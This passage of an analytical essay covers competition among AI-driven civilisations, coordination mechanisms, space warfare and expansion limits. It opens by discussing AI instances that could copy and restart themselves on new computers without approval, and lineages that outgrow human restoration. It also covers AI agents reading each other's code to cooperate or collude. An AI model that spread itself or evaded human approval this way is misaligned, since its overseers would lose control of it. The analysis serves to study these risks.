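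Engineers could measure self-repair with drills in a sealed environment. They would disable something all the instances depend on, count how many recovered without staff, and then count how many more the staff could restore. If 30 in 100 recovered alone and staff could restore another 40, the ratio of the first group to the second would be three quarters, close to the level at which helpfulness disappears in the illustration. Outside the laboratory, the most worrying sign would be systems that regularly found new computers and restarted themselves without anyone's approval.

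If fewer buyers paid for independent testing or acted on its results, that would suggest free riding had begun to reduce accuracy. The average behaviour of AI systems would be a poor guide, because it can stay good for many generations after selection starts to work against good behaviour.

Fast growth by self-directed lineages between failures would be weak evidence that a threshold had been crossed. In the illustration, an entirely self-directed lineage grows to about nine times the size of the best mixture over ten generations without a failure, but the next failure wipes it out. Stronger evidence would be self-directed lineages that kept their lead through several failures, either because people restored them anyway or because they no longer needed people to restore them.

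## Whether rivals can be prevented or held off

An incumbent whose copies all keep its goals can still lose to a rival that grows faster. It could stop such rivals from arising, reach agreements with them, or defend itself well enough to ignore them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether any of these will be possible. If none is, he expects an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

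An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi decides whether a future counts as evolutionary by comparing it with what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand if they could have chosen together. If an incumbent with 99.9% of resources lost them to a growth-maximiser, the result would almost certainly count. A future in which nobody was displaced could also count, if everyone survived by living in a way they disliked. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, doesn't count, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

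### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Farming was also hard to reverse, since a society that had grown tenfold on grain could not return to hunting and gathering without most of its people starving.

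People today seem to have more choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He argues that such freedom may not last. Like Bostrom, he thinks population growth could eventually push incomes back down to subsistence. Technology also changes so fast now that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but selection would have enough time if progress stopped.

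### A lower bound and its weak point

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government (the singleton of earlier sections), strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage, which makes holding resources much easier than seizing them. If such a future is certain without them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

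With invented figures of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.21. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first would reduce it to about 0.17.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions affect one another. Strong defence makes world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. Suppose defence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a world government has a 10% chance of forming if defence is strong and a 50% chance if defence is weak. The chance of no world government is then 70%, as before. But if none forms, the chance that defence is weak falls from 50% to 36%, which lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.15.

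Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, and this is the weak point of the argument. Competition might favour some of the things people value, as Millidge argues, or growth might stop before a slightly fitter rival had gained much. Patience offers less protection, because an agent that eventually starts spending on forests will have less left for weapons than a neighbour that never does. Meeting a condition doesn't rule out an evolutionary future either, since a world government could decay or fail to act. If an evolutionary future follows half the time when all three conditions are missing and a tenth of the time otherwise, its overall probability is about 18%. The product helps organise the question, but it's a lower bound only for someone who accepts the assumption.

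Assadi suggests that a world government could arise if an uneven burst of growth let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and he imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95%. But if that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 76%. Even a very large share might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery threatening Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

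### Why rivals fail to agree

Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Cheating was easy to notice because a boat in the wrong place would meet the one whose turn it was, whereas someone building a growth-maximiser in secret would be much harder to catch.

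Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational rivals may fight when both would prefer a deal. One reason is private information. For example, two powers might dispute 100 star systems in a war that would destroy the equivalent of five systems for each side. If both think the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 55 systems from fighting and the weaker side expects 35. Both would therefore prefer a 60–40 split. But if the stronger side thinks its chance is 75% and the weaker side thinks its own is 40%, they will insist on at least 70 and 35 systems, a total of more than the 100 available.

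Sharing information would solve this, but it can be dangerous. If the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, it would struggle to avoid helping an enemy find them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might eventually help.

The other reason is that neither side can guarantee it will keep the agreement later. As in the earlier bargain over galaxies, a side that gains territory can use it to demand more. One solution is for each side to deposit something valuable that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is a "treaty bot", a machine the rivals build together to enforce the agreement.

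A treaty bot works only if neither side can hide a trick in it. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write innocent-looking software that would cheat in nuclear disarmament inspections. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification might have prevented this trick, but they can't guarantee that both sides understand the specification the same way.

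Wealth might also make fighting less attractive. Most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so a rich person has little reason to risk everything to double their money. But a growth-maximiser might value every unit of resources equally, in which case it would accept a war that gave it a 60% chance of doubling its holdings and a 40% chance of losing them all.

### Agents that can read one another's code

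AI systems might find it easier to make trustworthy promises because they could show one another their code. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how programs that can read each other's code can still cooperate. The simplest, CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. This makes it safe from exploitation, but one extra space in the other program's code would end the cooperation.

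A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The statement is therefore provable, so both cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because no valid proof exists that it will cooperate. Researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, a proof-verification system.

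However, readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that if two fixed choices are an equilibrium in the original game, programs that always make those choices are also an equilibrium when everyone can read the code. So two programs that always defect are stable, because neither player can gain by replacing only its own.

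In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents based on language models played games by exchanging programs, and they learned to write code that analysed the opponent's program and adapted to it. But in these games the submitted program determines everything the player does. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and Assadi doubts that such a system could learn much more about itself from its code than people can learn from looking at their own brains. Agents like this might still put a deposit under the control of a short program that both sides could read. That could enforce an agreement they both wanted, but it wouldn't give a growth-maximiser a reason to accept limits on growth.

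Governments have coordinated successfully in other fields, for example to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build nuclear weapons, but it can't use force. Coordination over AI had not got this far by late 2026. Governments had discussed common rules, but no international body could inspect AI projects worldwide, and no global treaty limited how capable AI systems could be or how many copies could run. Existing agreements would therefore give an incumbent almost no protection against growth-maximisers.

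### Defence across empty space

A strong enough defence would make agreements unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them. Distances in space are much greater, and Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that they would strongly favour defenders.

He imagines Andromeda attacking the Milky Way from 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that can use all the galaxy's energy and has nothing left to invent. The attackers can combine lasers from many stars into a beam of about 10³⁵ watts, enough to tear the Earth apart within a few thousandths of a second. The defenders get no warning, because the beam travels as fast as any signal could. But the attackers see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million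 years to arrive. They can hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course.

If a habitat can stray from its predicted path at 1 kilometre a second, after 5 million years it could be about 17 light-years from where the attackers expect it. At a thousand shots a second, a beam 600 kilometres wide would take about nine trillion years to cover the area where the habitat could be.

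Projectiles can hit moving targets by steering as they approach. But one fired from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and deflecting it would take far less energy than launching it. The launch takes at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram. A laser could push the projectile sideways at 1 metre a second with about 7 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, using the pressure of light alone. If it did so when the projectile was a light-year away, the projectile would miss by about 35,000 kilometres. The projectile could steer back, so the defenders would also have to blind it or damage its engines, and they would waste many shots. Their main difficulty would be spotting a cold, dark object in time. Millidge expects them to use huge networks of sensors, and perhaps clouds of dust that would make projectiles glow.

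Invasion ships would be easier to see because they have to slow down. They would brake with fuel they carried, pointing their exhaust at the defenders for perhaps thousands of years. If they landed, they would face an established industry, and their own supplies from home would be millions of years away.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain, so even a paperclip-maker would do better not to attack. *Against the Empire* (2008) likewise argues that expanding into space takes a lot of resources and that conquering occupied sites would take far more. In a video about Millidge's analysis, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says the likely result is a patchwork of galaxies, each belonging to whoever settled it first. An incumbent could then keep its galaxies indefinitely, even if a growth-maximiser had taken most of the others.

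The safest civilisation would break up its stars for fuel and scatter its people and machines among billions of moving habitats. However, this would slow down large minds, which work fastest when their parts are close together. Millidge leaves out spying, hacking and persuasion, though he expects defenders to win at hacking because breaking good encryption is much harder than using it.

### Why attackers might still win

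The defender's advantage is much smaller at short range. Between stars 10 light-years apart, the attackers' information would be 20 years old when the beam arrived, instead of 5 million. Searching the area where the habitat in the earlier example might be would take them about 140 years instead of nine trillion. Millidge thinks defence would still have a small advantage at this distance. An attacker that got self-copying machines into a galaxy could then fight the rest of the war at short range.

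A young civilisation with all its industry on one planet or around one star is an easy target, so even one that could defend itself perfectly in a million years might first lose to a rival that started on the same planet. An attacker that hated the defenders enough could also keep bombarding a well-defended galaxy, even if it used more resources than it gained.

*Colder Wars*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. It compares the situation to the early Cold War, when some people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues for caution because no attacker can be sure of complete success. Habitats far from the victim's star might escape, or colony ships might already have left, and the survivors could retaliate.

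Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, proves a more general result about an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby. It can attack the other agent, collaborate with it or do neither, but it can't be sure that nobody else is there. An unseen third party might punish either an attack or restraint. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of this decision and found that ten assume everyone knows who all the players are.

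In one of Dam's examples, the neighbour is certain to attack. If no third party acts, striking first gives the agent 2.63 expected periods of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 for doing neither. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is no more than about 44.5%. Over 200 later periods, this limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, whether striking is better depends on what the agent believes unseen agents would do. An incumbent therefore can't justify a first strike just by showing that a rival is dangerous, and it can't justify restraint that way either, because every choice has a limit below one half unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it.

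Distance offers little protection against a weapon that spreads by itself. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about self-copying machines and vacuum decay because any one of many independent groups could start either one. If a galaxy contained a million such groups, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting a disaster of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so within 100,000 years would be about 63%. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered at all. But the calculation shows why an incumbent might want to control every settlement, even if none could defeat it in a war.

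### When the universe separates its inhabitants

The expansion of the universe will create a barrier that nothing can cross. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but the space between groups of galaxies keeps stretching. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that in about 150 billion years even light will no longer be able to travel from one group to the next. A signal sent today can only ever reach galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years, which make up less than 5% of those we can see. These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating. The standard model of cosmology predicts that it will, but astronomers haven't settled the question.

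This separation would protect an incumbent only from rivals outside its own group. Andromeda is part of the Local Group, so the war Millidge describes would remain possible after all other groups had become unreachable. To be permanently safe, an incumbent would need to control its whole group or trust everyone else in it.

Expansion also limits central control. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) explains that the faster a civilisation spreads, the more of its territory can never send a message home. If colonists leave now and always travel at a fraction v of the speed of light relative to nearby galaxies, the share of their eventual territory that is permanently out of contact is

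1 − 1/(1 + v)³

At half the speed of light this is about 70%, and at 98% it's about 87%. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a home planet loses control almost as soon as interstellar expansion begins. This rules out giving orders from a capital, but the incumbent could still send a copy of a trusted AI system with every ship, as in MacAskill's plan for preserving a constitution. This approach would depend entirely on getting that system right before the ships left.

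### Rivals from elsewhere

A civilisation that has suppressed competition at home might still meet one that hasn't. The other civilisation could have gone through billions of years of selection for fast growth. In a footnote, Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that the problem of controlling competition returns each time civilisations from different planets meet.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when this might happen. It defines "grabby" civilisations as those that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, last until another such civilisation displaces them, and prevent independent rivals from arising in those regions. The model's three parameters are how often these civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how strongly their chance of appearing grows over time.

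The last parameter depends on how many very unlikely steps evolution must complete to produce such a civilisation. With six steps, the chance of completing them grows with the sixth power of the time available, so twice as much time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should then appear late, around small stars that last far longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues argue that humans appeared so early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for later ones to begin. They also infer that these civilisations expand very fast, because we would probably see slower ones.

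On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Our descendants might meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The model doesn't predict whether they would fight or keep peaceful borders.

Carlsmith doubts that such a meeting is likely. He thinks the simplest and most natural explanation for seeing no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare in a very large universe, so there may be nobody within reach. The grabby aliens model, by comparison, relies on a long chain of reasoning. Its evidence from timing is also weaker if planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life. With six steps and no suitable planet lasting longer than 10 billion years, humans could be as late as the 10.6th percentile of arrivals, which is only a mild coincidence. Hanson and colleagues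 reply that setting such a strict limit means assuming advanced life can arise only in ways much like its history on Earth.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that machines can spread without visibly changing whole galaxies. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence both that nobody is expanding and that aliens expand quickly. Millidge points out that life on Earth has been visible from space for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. This is evidence against hostile neighbours, but not against civilisations too far away to have seen it.

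Carlsmith thinks that if a growth-maximising civilisation arrived, an incumbent that had given up growth would lose or get caught in an arms race. Millidge's analysis gives a prepared incumbent a better chance, at least of keeping the galaxies it already held. *Strategy for the Search* is more optimistic still, arguing that distant civilisations share no physical resources worth fighting over and will tend to cooperate. But two expanding civilisations could both want the empty galaxies between them.

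An incumbent might have little time to claim those galaxies even after seeing its rival. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that almost any visible civilisation would limit a newcomer's expansion. If astronomers saw a civilisation start to spread at 98% of the speed of light from a billion light-years away, its frontier would already be 20 million light-years from them, ignoring the expansion of space.

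If the incumbent didn't know where its rivals were, a short delay would matter much less than a permanently lower speed. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light-years apart and both can expand at 98% of the speed of light. If the incumbent delayed its departure by 1,000 years to decide how to restrain growth-maximisers, the boundary between them would move about 490 light-years towards its home. If it instead always travelled at half its rival's speed, the boundary would move about 167 million light-years.
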